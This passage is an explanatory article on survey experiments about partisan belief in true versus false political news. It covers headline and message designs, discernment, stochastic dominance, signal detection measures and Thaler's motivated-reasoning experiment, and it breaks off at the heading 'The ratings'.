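# Do Partisans Believe False News More Than True News? Evidence from Survey Experiments

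## How survey experiments test belief in political news

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary part of what people see before they answer. Political scientists, psychologists and economists use this method to study belief in political news. They show people a mix of true and false news items and ask how likely each one is to be true. They then compare the answers to learn whether people find true news more credible than false news, and whether this changes when an item suits the party they favour.

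Survey experiments on belief in political news use two main designs. In the headline design, people rate real headlines that fact-checkers or editors have sorted into true and false. In the message design, a computer sends each person a true or false statement about a number, such as a crime rate, and the person judges whether the source is honest.

### The 2016 election

False political stories are old, but the question of whether people believe them became urgent with the US presidential election of November 2016. Shortly after the vote, BuzzFeed News found that the 20 top false election stories on Facebook had drawn slightly more than 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments in the last three months of the campaign, compared with just under 7.4 million for the 20 top stories from major news sites (The Independent, *Facebook fake news performed better than real stories during the election*).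 One false story, from a Macedonian site, quoted Hillary Clinton as saying she wished people like Donald Trump would run for office, and drew more than 481,000 engagements (BuzzFeed News, *Viral fake election news outperformed real news on Facebook*). That same month, Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year, defining it as circumstances in which facts shape public opinion less than appeals to emotion do (BBC News, *'Post-truth' declared word of the year by Oxford Dictionaries*).

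Some commentators suggested that Trump would have lost the 2016 election without false news stories. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, sought better evidence for this debate. Share counts cannot settle it, because people share some stories they doubt and don't share everything they believe. A false story can change a vote only if someone reads and believes it, which is why Bryanov and Vziatysheva (2021), in *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, treat the perceived credibility of such stories as a central concern for research.

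Researchers had studied false political beliefs well before 2016. When Sarah Palin wrote on Facebook in August 2009 that Barack Obama's health reform would create a "death panel", pollsters were soon asking Americans whether they believed it. But answering a poll question about a rumour is not much like seeing a story in a news feed. After 2016, researchers turned to items presented as news, very often using both false and true ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, counted over 4,000 scientific articles on false news since the 2016 election.

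### Words for false content

False news is a news item or message whose central claim is untrue. In July 2016, for example, a website called WTOE 5 News falsely reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, and Facebook users shared the story more than a million times. The site's "About" page described its contents as satire or fantasy, but the article carried no such warning.

"Fake news" usually has a narrower meaning than "false news". Allcott and Gentzkow use it only for articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers". Politicians also use the phrase to insult reporting they dislike, which makes it an awkward term for research.

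Misinformation is false content, whatever the sender's intent. It includes reporters' honest mistakes, such as the incorrect report that Trump had removed a bust of Martin Luther King Jr. from the Oval Office. Disinformation is false or misleading content from someone who knows that it is. Allcott and Gentzkow give the example of a website, made to look like a Denver newspaper's, that invented a story about an FBI agent who was suspected over the leak of Clinton's emails and then died in a murder-suicide. The chapter *Misinformation, Disinformation, and Online Propaganda* (2020) treats disinformation as the deliberate part of misinformation, and adds that intent can be harder to prove than falsehood. For example, Nyhan notes in *Facts and Myths about Misperceptions* that nobody knows whether Palin believed her "death panel" claim or meant to deceive.

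The distinction hardly comes up for someone rating a headline, who has to decide whether the claim is true and usually cannot find out what its writer had in mind.

### The headline design

Headline studies generally take false headlines from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and true ones from mainstream outlets. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, for example, used 16 headlines that Snopes had rated false and 16 true ones from a news website, all from the summer of 2019. The researchers put every headline in the same font and cut every picture to the same size so that the layout would not reveal which headlines were true.

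Participants, typically on a computer at home, see headlines one after another. Each may look like a Facebook post, with a photograph, an opening line and the name of the outlet, or it may be a bare sentence. In the 67 papers that Pfänder and Altay reviewed, the average participant rated about 20 items. In the simplest design, participants answer yes or no to whether the headline is accurate. On the most common scale, they answer "how accurate is the claim in the above headline" with a number from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Other researchers use five, six or seven points.

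An item's perceived veracity is how true a person rates it. Someone who rates the Pope's endorsement 3 out of 4 perceives it as fairly accurate, though it is false. Researchers use different words in the question, and *Spotting false news and doubting true news* includes studies that ask about accuracy, credibility, trustworthiness or reliability.

Researchers often randomise the order of the headlines, and often the selection too. In one experiment that *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* draws on, each participant judged 18 false and 18 real headlines in random order. Allcott and Gentzkow showed each person 15 headlines drawn at random from a list of 30, half of which favoured Clinton and half Trump. Some of the 30 were placebos, false headlines that the two economists had made up and that had never circulated. They used the number of people who "remembered" a placebo from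 the campaign to gauge how reliable memory was. Other experimenters randomise the task. In the study with the 32 matched headlines, about half the participants first rated the headlines for interest, and the rest first rated them for truthfulness.

A partisan is a person who favours one party over another. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a party, so they ask about party preference, usually in one of two ways. For *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, researchers asked people which party they identified with, then asked those who named neither whether they leaned towards one, and counted the leaners as partisans. For *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) had people rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who rates the Democrats 80 and the Republicans 20 is a Democratic partisan, and the 60-point gap measures the strength of that partisanship.

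Researchers also classify each headline by the party it favors, commonly through a pretest in which a separate group rates a large pool of headlines. A headline is concordant for people whose party it favors and discordant for people whose party it hurts. The invented story about the dead FBI agent, which insinuates something sinister about Clinton, is concordant for Republicans and discordant for Democrats.

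Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* that the choice of headlines can decide a study's outcome and that researchers' own biases easily enter it. For example, *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* tested whether rewards for accuracy would reduce partisan bias, so the researchers openly chose 16 headlines, from 225 pretested ones, on which Republicans and Democrats already disagreed a good deal. That was sensible for their purpose, but the partisan gap on those headlines doesn't show how large the gap is in the news at large.

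Many studies use false stories that are months or years old and that fact-checkers refuted long ago. *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo* criticises this practice and also objects that participants often see only a headline or an opening line and cannot read on. Asking about accuracy may also change the behaviour under study, since a person who has just been asked whether a headline is accurate is probably paying more attention to accuracy than a person scrolling through Facebook.

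### Discernment and partisan bias

Two numbers sum up most headline studies. Discernment is how much higher a person or group rates true news than false news. Partisan bias is how much higher they rate concordant news than discordant news, whatever its truth. Suppose a Democrat rates equal numbers of four kinds of headline on the four-point scale, with these averages (the figures are invented):

| | True | False | Average |
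|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant (suits Democrats) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Discordant (suits Republicans) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 1.8 | |

This person rates true headlines 3.0 on average and false ones 1.8, so their discernment is 1.2 points. They rate headlines that suit their party 2.7 on average and those that don't 2.1, so their partisan bias is 0.6 points. So someone can be good at telling true from false and still lean towards one side. Discernment is larger than partisan bias when true but unwelcome headlines score higher than false but welcome ones. Here the scores are 2.8 and 2.2 respectively. If they were swapped, partisan bias would be larger than discernment.

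Averages may not show where on the scale the ratings differ, so some researchers compare cumulative distributions, which give the share of ratings at or below each point.

### The message design

Even when researchers match headlines carefully, the false ones describe different events from the true ones and may be stranger or more sensational. The message design removes these differences by randomly assigning each person a true or a false message on a given question.

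In Thaler's version, participants read that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Obama took office, and guess the rate for 2016, at the end of his presidency. They are told to give a guess that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A participant who guesses 57 might then see the question again on the next page, with the message "The answer is less than your previous guess of 57.0" below it.

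The computer picks at random whether the message comes from True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. If the real figure is below 57, True News sends "less than" and Fake News sends "greater than". If it is above 57, each sends the opposite message. The participant knows these rules but not which source sent the message, and rates the chance that it was True News by choosing one of eleven buttons, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10.

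Participants earn points for their answers, and more points raise their chance of a $10 bonus. Someone who says there is a 7 in 10 chance that the source is True News earns 91 points if it was True News and 51 if it was Fake News, while an answer of 5 in 10 earns 75 points either way. The scoring is set so that people do best on average by reporting what they really think. Participants then repeat the routine for other questions, including some on refugees and crime, gun laws and climate change, and a few with no political content, such as the latitude of the geographic centre of the United States.

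Concordance is defined as it is for headlines. Thaler assumed that Republicans would rather believe that murder rose under Obama and that Democrats would rather believe it did not, so "greater than" is concordant for a Republican and "less than" is concordant for a Democrat.

The simple design of message experiments has two drawbacks. People don't encounter news as a single sentence about their own guess, without the outlet, picture or story they ordinarily use to judge a report. Less obviously, participants have already used what they know about the murder rate to make their guess, so they have little left to help them tell a true message from a false one. Poor discernment in a message experiment is therefore weaker evidence of gullibility than poor discernment among headlines would be. This matters for the claim that partisans trust false news more than true news, because that claim is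 based largely on message experiments.

### Bayesian updating and motivated reasoning

Thaler asked for a guess in the middle to separate party bias from differences in what people already believed. If a Republican finds a story about a corrupt Democratic senator more credible than a Democrat does, party loyalty may have biased the Republican's judgement. But the Republican may also have read other reports about the senator, thought corruption likely, and reasonably found one more report easy to accept.

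The sensible kind of response is Bayesian updating, which means changing a belief by exactly as much as the evidence and one's earlier belief warrant, regardless of what one wants to be true. A person who hears from a usually reliable friend that the local library is closed on Mondays should become fairly sure of it. If the friend says the library has burnt down, and the person walked past it an hour ago, the person should be more doubtful.

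Motivated reasoning means processing information in a distorted way that favours conclusions one would like to be true. In politics, it would lead a Republican to trust a report of rising crime under Obama more than the evidence warrants, because they want it to be true.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) sets out two rival accounts of partisan bias, one based on the comfort of having cherished beliefs confirmed and the other on the strength of people's prior beliefs. The two are hard to tell apart with headlines, since people tend to already hold the beliefs they would like to hold. Nyhan calls them "often observationally equivalent".

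Asking for a median guess is meant to separate the effect of partisanship from that of earlier beliefs. A participant who says the murder rate is equally likely to be above or below 57 has no reason to find "greater than" more or less believable than "less than". A Bayesian would trust both messages equally, regardless of party or how high the guess was. If Republicans still trust "greater than" more and Democrats trust "less than" more, earlier beliefs about crime cannot easily explain the difference, provided the guesses were true medians.

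## Comparing ratings through cumulative distributions

Both designs produce two sets of ratings, one for true news and one for false. Discernment is the difference between their averages, and the cumulative distributions show where on the scale that difference arises.

### Cumulative curves and dominance

In a cumulative distribution, F(x) stands for the share of ratings at or below x, so F(2) is 25% if a quarter of the ratings are 1s or 2s. Suppose people rate a set of true and false headlines on the four-point accuracy scale, with these invented results:

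| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true-news ratings | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Share of false-news ratings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| True news, at or below | 10% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| False news, at or below | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap between the curves | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows are the two cumulative curves. The height of a curve at any point on the scale is the share of ratings at or below that point. A lower curve therefore means fewer low ratings and more trust, which is easy to read backwards. The curve for true news is lower until both reach 100% at the top of the scale.

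True news here has first-order stochastic dominance over false news, meaning that F(x) for true news is never above F(x) for false news and is below it for at least one x. Lee and Whang (2023), in *PySDTest*, give two other conditions that are nearly equivalent. The first is that when the ratings for each type of news are sorted from lowest to highest, the true-news rating is at least as high at every rank. The second is that the average score for true news is at least as high under any scoring that never gives a better rating fewer points.

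The last condition is useful because the numbers 1 to 4 are only labels. We don't know whether the step from "not at all accurate" to "not very accurate" is as big as the step from "somewhat" to "very". When one curve dominates, the same set of ratings has the higher average however the labels are spaced.

The curves also determine the mean ratings. On a four-point scale, the mean equals 4 minus the sum of F(1), F(2) and F(3). For true news that is 4 − (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 2.9, and for false news it is 4 − (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 2.0. The group's discernment, which is the difference between these means, therefore equals the sum of the gaps between the curves, 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9, or the area between them.

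Another way to compare the two sets of ratings is to draw one true item and one false item at random and see which is rated higher. A true item rated 4 beats the 90% of false items rated below 4 and ties with the other 10%. Across all four ratings, the true item wins 63% of the time, ties 21% of the time and loses 16% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the chance that the true item comes out ahead is 0.63 + 0.105 = 0.735. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither kind of news tends to be rated higher.

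### When the curves cross

Now suppose that the true headlines strike most people as a little doubtful, while the false ones split the audience:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true-news ratings | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of false-news ratings | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| True news, at or below | 10% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| False news, at or below | 50% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

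True and false news both have a mean rating of 2.3. Half of the false-news ratings are outright rejections, compared with a tenth of the true-news ratings, but the top rating is four times as common for false news. The cumulative curve for true news starts 40 percentage points below the curve for false news, then runs 10 and 30 points above it at the next two ratings. These differences cancel, so a researcher who looked only at means would report that people rate true and false news alike.

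Neither kind of news dominates here, so which has the higher average depends on how the answers are scored. If "very accurate" were scored 6 instead of 4, false news would average 3.1 and true news 2.5. If "not at all accurate" were scored −1 instead of 1, true news would average 2.1 and false news 1.3. Lee and Whang show that whenever two curves cross, each side has the higher average under some increasing scoring. The random draw favours the true item, by 0.555 to 0.445.

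The most relevant comparison depends on the question. Someone worried about a small group of fervent believers would look at the top of the scale, where false news has a much larger share of its ratings than true news does.

### ROC curves, d′ and c

Psychologists reach the same quantities through signal detection theory. In the version for news, each item seems more or less true to the reader, who calls it "true" if that impression passes some cut-off. The answers then depend on sensitivity, which is how far apart true and false items seem, and response bias, which is a general lean towards saying "true" or "false" whatever the item.

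The hit rate, H, is the share of true items that the reader calls true, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false items that the reader calls true. A rating scale gives several pairs of H and FA, because a researcher can draw the line between "true" and "false" at any point on it. In the first example, counting only 4s as "true" gives H = 0.3 and FA = 0.1. Adding 3s gives H = 0.7 and FA = 0.3, and adding 2s as well gives H = 0.9 and FA = 0.6.

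The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Each hit rate is 1 minus a point on the true-news cumulative curve, and each false-alarm rate is 1 minus the matching point on the false-news curve, so the ROC curve plots the two cumulative distributions against each other. It stays on or above the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, if true news dominates, and on or below it if false news dominates. In the second example, the curve crosses from below the diagonal to above it.

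Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, measure the area under the curve by joining the points with straight lines and adding up the strips:

Area = ½ × Σ (H<sub>k+1</sub> + H<sub>k</sub>) × (FA<sub>k+1</sub> − FA<sub>k</sub>)

In the first example, the strips are 0.015, 0.1, 0.24 and 0.38, which add up to 0.735. The strips always add up to the chance that a random true item is rated higher than a random false one, if ties count as half.

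When people answer only "true" or "false", there is one pair of rates and no real curve. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, use two other measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity as the distance between the average true item and the average false one, in standard deviations. The second, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is positive when someone leans towards answering "false" and negative when they lean towards "true". Someone with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of 4.65 and a c of 0. A perfect score would make d′ infinite, so researchers move rates of 0 and 1 slightly inwards before calculating it.

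In an example from *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news in study A, and 80% and 50% in study B. Discernment is 30 percentage points and d′ is 0.84 in both studies. But c is +0.42 in study A, where people wrongly doubt a lot of true news, and −0.42 in study B, where they wrongly believe a lot of false news. Study A has a scepticism bias, meaning that people wrongly doubt true news more often than they wrongly believe false news.

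These formulas assume that the impressions made by true and false items both follow normal curves with the same spread. If that held in the first example, d′ would be the same wherever one drew the line. Instead, d′ is 1.03, 1.05 and 0.76 as the line moves up the scale, so the assumption holds only roughly. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on this assumption.

Researchers who pool many studies often have only means and standard deviations. They use Cohen's d, the gap in means divided by the typical spread of the ratings:

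d = (mean<sub>true</sub> − mean<sub>false</sub>) / √[(SD<sub>true</sub>² + SD<sub>false</sub>²) / 2]

With equal normal distributions, d converts easily to the area. The difference between a random true rating and a random false one is then normal too, with an average of d standard deviations and a spread of √2 of them. The chance that it is above zero is

Area = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. In the first example d is 0.93, which converts to 0.74, very near the exact 0.735. The pooled d of 1.12 in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* converts to about 0.79.

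### The dispute over mean-difference scores

Psychologists disagree about whether a gap in mean ratings is a fair measure of discernment. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that the gap mixes what people think of the items with how they use the scale. Higham had met this problem as a lecturer after moving from Canada, where the average essay earned about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. Higham had to lower a whole batch of marks without thinking any worse of the essays.

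Higham and colleagues show that such shifts don't cancel when researchers subtract one mean from another. They model readers who rate items on a seven-point scale and to whom true items seem one standard deviation truer than false ones. Each reader turns impressions into ratings with six cut-offs. The gap in means is 0.997 when the cut-offs are spread evenly, 1.184 when the reader is stricter, and 2.180 when the cut-offs bunch together so that most ratings are 1 or 7. The gap more than doubles even though the readers are equally good at telling true from false in all three cases, while the area under the ROC curve varies by only 0.019.

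The same worry had already come up in research on logic puzzles. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) discusses evidence that a well-known effect may be an artefact of such measures. In this effect, the believability of a conclusion changes how well people judge an argument's validity.

Much of the argument about news concerns *Bad News*, a browser game in which the player spreads false stories to win followers and is supposed to learn to spot them. In one experiment, players rated both true and false items as less reliable after the game. The drop was larger for false items, so by the usual measure their discernment had improved. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the ratings of the 1,216 players and found that the average area rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, while an index of bias towards "false" rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

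Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did the same for five earlier papers on *Bad News* and a similar game, and concluded that the games mostly made people more doubtful of all news. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, the area did rise, from 0.88 to 0.91, but they considered the difference almost negligible. In another, it rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, but also from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, a later study with Indian headlines, likewise reports a shift towards "false" and no significant gain in discrimination when the analysis is limited to the condition that matched the original experiment.

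Defenders of the games replied using the critics' own method. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation improved discrimination without increasing response bias. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't help. Whether the games work is still open, but the two sides now agree more about measurement. Altay and Pfänder, who used mean differences in their own meta-analysis, also say that simple discernment scores conflate sensitivity with response bias.

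This criticism matters less when the question is which kind of news people trust more. A reader who doesn't know which items are false cannot apply one set of cut-offs to the true items and another to the false ones. In this model, the way people use the scale can inflate or shrink a gap in mean ratings, but it cannot create one if true and false items seem equally true. It can still distort comparisons of gap size across groups, across scales, or before and after a treatment.

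Partisan bias is more vulnerable to this problem because readers can usually tell which party a headline favors, and they could set a lower threshold for calling a headline true when it favors their own. Batailler and colleagues accordingly expect partisan bias to appear in c, the measure of response bias. But a welcome headline may seem truer to readers, or they may find it equally doubtful and be readier to say "true". Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that measures of response bias change in either case, so c cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

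The ROC area also depends on the reader's cut-off when answers are yes or no, because it then reduces to ½ × (1 + H − FA), a rescaling of the difference in rates. A reader with a d′ of 1 and a neutral cut-off accepts 69% of true items and 31% of false ones, which gives an area of 0.69. With a much stricter cut-off, the same reader accepts 31% and 7%, and the area falls to 0.62. For yes-or-no data, d′ is the safer measure, provided that the normal curves are a fair approximation.

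### What dominance leaves open

Dominance shows which kind of news people rate higher, but not by how much. If 11% of false-news ratings were 1s and 29% were 4s, against 10% and 30% for true news, with everything else equal, true news would still dominate, though its mean would be only 0.03 higher. A claim of dominance therefore needs a measure of the difference, such as the gap in means or the ROC area. People may also have little trust in the dominant kind of news, if they doubt the other kind even more.

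One distribution of ratings can dominate another even if some people's own ratings go the other way. Suppose Anna rates a true item 2 and a false one 3, while Ben rates the true item 4 and the false one 1. The true ratings are 2 and 4, and the false ratings are 1 and 3, so true news dominates, even though Anna rated the false item higher. Similarly, Thaler reports that false news dominates true news on political questions, but many participants may still have trusted true messages more.

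The curves also cannot show why ratings differ, since motivated reasoning, earlier beliefs and the researchers' choice of headlines can all produce the same pattern.

### Repeated ratings and coarse scales

Each participant usually rates many items, and researchers often pool all the ratings into two curves, one for true news and one for false. Pooling can make the curves differ even when no participant rates true and false news differently. Suppose Anna trusts everything and always answers 4, while Ben trusts nothing and always answers 1. By chance, Anna sees 12 false items and 8 true ones, and Ben sees 8 false and 12 true. In the pooled ratings, 60% of false items get a 4, compared with 40% of true items, so the false-news distribution dominates. Showing everyone equal numbers of true and false items prevents this, and random assignment makes it unlikely in a large sample. Thaler also subtracts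 each person's average rating in some comparisons, which removes such differences directly.

Pooling can hide discernment too. If Anna gives every true item a 4 and every false one a 3, and Ben gives them 2 and 1, each has a perfect ROC area of 1. Pool their ratings and the area drops to 0.75, because Anna rated false items higher than Ben rated true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoid this in their statistical tests by calculating an area for each participant and averaging. But individual areas can be very crude. In their largest study, each person rated two true items and three false ones, which gives only six true-false pairs to compare.

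Repeated ratings also provide less information than their number suggests. If 100 people each rate ten true headlines, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 ratings estimate the average about as precisely as 357 independent ratings would. Thaler accounts for this by clustering standard errors by person across 7,902 ratings. A similar problem arises with headlines, since a thousand people may all rate the same 16.

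Coarse scales make dominance easier to claim. With yes-or-no answers, the curves can differ at only one point, so one kind of news dominates unless there is an exact tie. If the people in the second example had answered yes or no, with 3s and 4s becoming "yes", 40% would have accepted false news and 30% true news. False news would dominate, and the answers would hide the fact that the curves cross on the original scale. Dominance across the eleven buttons in Thaler's experiment is therefore a stronger finding than dominance on a yes-or-no scale.

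The choice of scale may also affect the effect size. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, the average d was 1.28 in studies with four-point scales, about 0.9 with yes-or-no answers and just under 0.9 with six-point scales. These studies differed in other ways, so the scale may not be the cause, but it would be unwise to read much into a modest difference between two studies that used different scales.

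### Testing for dominance

Two curves estimated from a sample will differ somewhat by chance. *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions* (2018) traces the usual test to work by McFadden in 1989. The test assumes that one distribution dominates the other and measures the largest violation. To test whether true news dominates false news, a researcher finds the point where the curve for true news rises furthest above the curve for false news and multiplies that distance by the square root of the sample size.

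Lee and Whang describe several ways to decide whether the violation is too large to be due to chance. In one, the researcher pools all the ratings, draws two new samples from the pool and records the largest violation. After thousands of repetitions, the researcher rejects dominance if the real violation is larger than 95% of the simulated ones. This procedure assumes that the samples are independent, but Lee and Whang also describe a method based on smaller subsamples that remains valid when the two sets of ratings depend on each other, as they do when the same people gave both.

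Passing such a test is weak evidence of dominance, since a small sample may not reveal a violation. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016), in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, say that it is "simply wrong" to treat a failure to reject dominance as a guarantee of it. They would prefer to reject the opposite hypothesis, that dominance does not hold. But no useful test can do so in general, because a change in the extreme tails of a distribution that is too small to show up in the sample can create or destroy dominance.

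This obstacle is much smaller for ratings. A four-point scale has no hidden tails, and dominance depends on only three gaps. A researcher can test whether each one is clearly above zero. In the first example, the smallest gap is 20 percentage points, at a rating of 3. With 100 independent ratings of each kind of news, its standard error is about 5.5 points, so it is clearly above zero. With only 20 of each, the standard error is about 12 points and the gap falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, even though the curves would look the same.

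Permutation tests need more care with ratings. They repeatedly shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among the ratings to see what chance alone would produce. *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* (2025) leaves open whether these tests are valid for the hypothesis of dominance when both variables are discrete, as ratings are.

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues also suggest measuring how close dominance comes to holding. One measure is the share of ranks at which the set of ratings that should be lower has the higher rating, after both sets are sorted from lowest to highest. In the first example that share is zero. In the second, where the means were equal, false news has the higher rating at 30% of ranks, true news has it at 40%, and the two tie at the remaining 30%.

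## The view that partisans trust false news more than true news

The main evidence for this view comes from the message experiment that Thaler ran in June 2018 and published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2024. On political questions, participants rated false messages as more believable than true ones, and this held across the whole rating scale. Whether this shows that they trusted false news depends on what the experiment counted as a false message.

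Thaler recruited 1,387 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Of these, 1,300 finished the study and 987 passed the checks for attention and comprehension. One check asked for the current year and required participants to rate the message about their answer with complete certainty. The sample leaned left, and people who preferred the Democratic Party made about 70% of the guesses. Among its Republicans, 76% approved of Donald Trump's performance, compared with 87% of Republicans in a Gallup poll taken at about the same time.

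### The questions and the payments

Each participant answered 14 questions. Nine were political, three were neutral, one concerned the participant's own score and one was the check. Two of the neutral questions asked for the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States, and the third asked for a number that a computer would draw at random between 0 and 100. Most political questions opened with a sentence on what each side believes. These are the nine, with any comparison figure in brackets:

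| Political question | Answer | "Greater than" suits |
|---|---|---|
| US murders and manslaughters per million people in 2016 (54 in 2008) | 53 | Republicans |
| Percentage of Americans born into the poorest fifth of families in 1980–85 who rose out of it | 64.9 | Republicans |
| Percentage of job applicants with Black-sounding names who got a call back (9.65 for White-sounding names) | 6.45 | Republicans |
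| Girls' average grade in high-school maths, out of 4 (3.04 for boys) | 3.15 | Democrats |
| Violent crimes per 100,000 people in Germany in 2017, after the arrival of Syrian refugees (224.0 in 2014) | 228.2 | Republicans |
| Percentage of scientists who think climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87 | Democrats |
| Homicides a year in Australia after its 1996 gun law (319.8 before) | 318.6 | Republicans |
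| Republicans as a percentage of journalists who belong to either party | 19.8 | Democrats |
| Democrats' average score in the study (70.83 for Republicans) | 72.44 | Democrats |

The last column lists what Thaler assumed each side would like to be true. On every question, the two parties' average guesses differed in the assumed direction.

A guess earned 100 points minus its distance from the answer. This rule rewards people for reporting the median of their beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the murder rate is above 50. Raising the guess from 50 to 51 gains a point 60% of the time and loses one 40% of the time, so it increases the expected score. Raising the guess stops helping when the answer is equally likely to be above or below it. Participants also chose lower and upper bounds so that the answer had an even chance of falling between them.

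A different rule applied to the rating of the source. If *a* is the stated chance that the message came from True News, the points are

Points if it was True News = 100 × [1 − (1 − *a*)²]

Points if it was Fake News = 100 × (1 − *a*²)

Someone who answers 8 in 10 therefore earns 96 points if the source was True News and 36 if it was Fake News. If they really think the chance is 60%, they can expect 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 36 = 72 points. The honest answer, 6 in 10, earns 84 or 64 points, for an expected score of 76. Exaggerating lowers the expected score by four points, and each point added at most a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning $10. Exaggerating therefore costs at most four cents on average, a small price for the pleasure of backing one's own side.

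### Why a Bayesian learns nothing from the message

Take a participant who guesses that the murder rate was 57 and who thinks, before seeing any message, that the source is True News with probability *p*. The message "greater than" can arise in two ways. Either the rate is above 57 and True News sent the message, which has probability ½*p*, or the rate is below 57 and Fake News sent it, which has probability ½(1 − *p*). By Bayes' rule,

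P(True News | "greater than") = ½*p* / [½*p* + ½(1 − *p*)] = *p*

The same sum for "less than" also gives *p*. Neither message should change the participant's view of the source.

Thaler writes the rule in log odds, where logit(*p*) means log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]:

logit(*a*) = logit(*p*) + log[P(message | True News) / P(message | Fake News)]

Both probabilities in the last term are ½, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. This makes the test robust to several well-known mistakes. Underreacting to evidence amounts to shrinking the last term, which stays at zero. Giving the prior too much or too little weight shifts a person's rating equally after either message. None of these mistakes would make a Republican trust "greater than" more than "less than".

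Motivated reasoning would. In Thaler's model, people act as if they had received an extra signal pointing towards what they would like to be true. After "greater than", the rating is

logit(*a*) = logit(*p*) + φ × [*m*(above) − *m*(below)]

and after "less than" the bracket changes sign. Here *m*(above) is how attractive the person finds the possibility that the answer is above their guess, and *m*(below) is the same for below. The factor φ, which Thaler calls susceptibility, is zero for a Bayesian. If *p* is ½ and the added term is 0.2 for some Republican, they will rate "greater than" at 55% and "less than" at 45%. The experiment measures only the product of motive and susceptibility, so a large gap could come from strong wishes or from weak resistance to them.

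The argument holds only if the guess is a true median. Suppose a Bayesian Republican says 57 but thinks there is a 55% chance that the rate is higher. If *p* is ½, they would rate "greater than" at 55% and "less than" at 45%. So a small error in the guess can produce the same ratings as a motive would.

### How false messages come to suit the reader

So far the theory predicts that people will trust concordant messages more than discordant ones, but not how a message's truth affects their trust. The link between truth and trust comes from the mistakes people make in their first guesses.

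The correct answer to the crime question is 53. Participants who preferred the Republican Party guessed 55.9 on average, and those who preferred the Democratic Party guessed 49.6. For the typical Republican, the true message is therefore "less than" and the false one is "greater than". For the typical Democrat, the two are reversed. In both cases, the true message is unwelcome and the false one is welcome.

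On average, both Republicans and Democrats guessed too low on upward mobility, so the true message for both was that the answer was greater than their guess. That message is welcome to Republicans, who would like to believe that poor children moved up after Ronald Reagan's tax cuts, and unwelcome to Democrats.

| Question and typical reader | Average guess | True message | False message | Which one suits the reader |
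|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Republican | 55.9 (too high) | less than | greater than | False |
| Crime, Democrat | 49.6 (too low) | greater than | less than | False |
| Mobility, Republican | Too low | greater than | less than | True |
| Mobility, Democrat | Too low | greater than | less than | False |

More generally, if each party's average guess leans toward its own side, the false message suits both parties' typical readers when the truth lies between the two guesses. When the truth is above or below both guesses, the false message suits one typical reader and the true message suits the other. The true message never suits both, so false messages have a built-in advantage, and its size depends on the questions. Several questions on Thaler's list, such as those about the murder rate and Australian homicides, have answers that barely differ from the comparison figure. On such questions,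 the truth can easily fall between one party's guess of a rise and the other's guess of a fall.

Thaler also argues that people's current beliefs partly reflect past motivated reasoning, so someone whose guess is too high probably finds high answers attractive, whatever their party. For example, a Republican who doubts that tax cuts help the poor may guess low on mobility and be glad to hear "less than". If so, people should trust messages that reinforce their errors more than messages that correct them, even when both suit their party equally well. In this experiment, every false message reinforces an error and every true one corrects it.

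### The ratings

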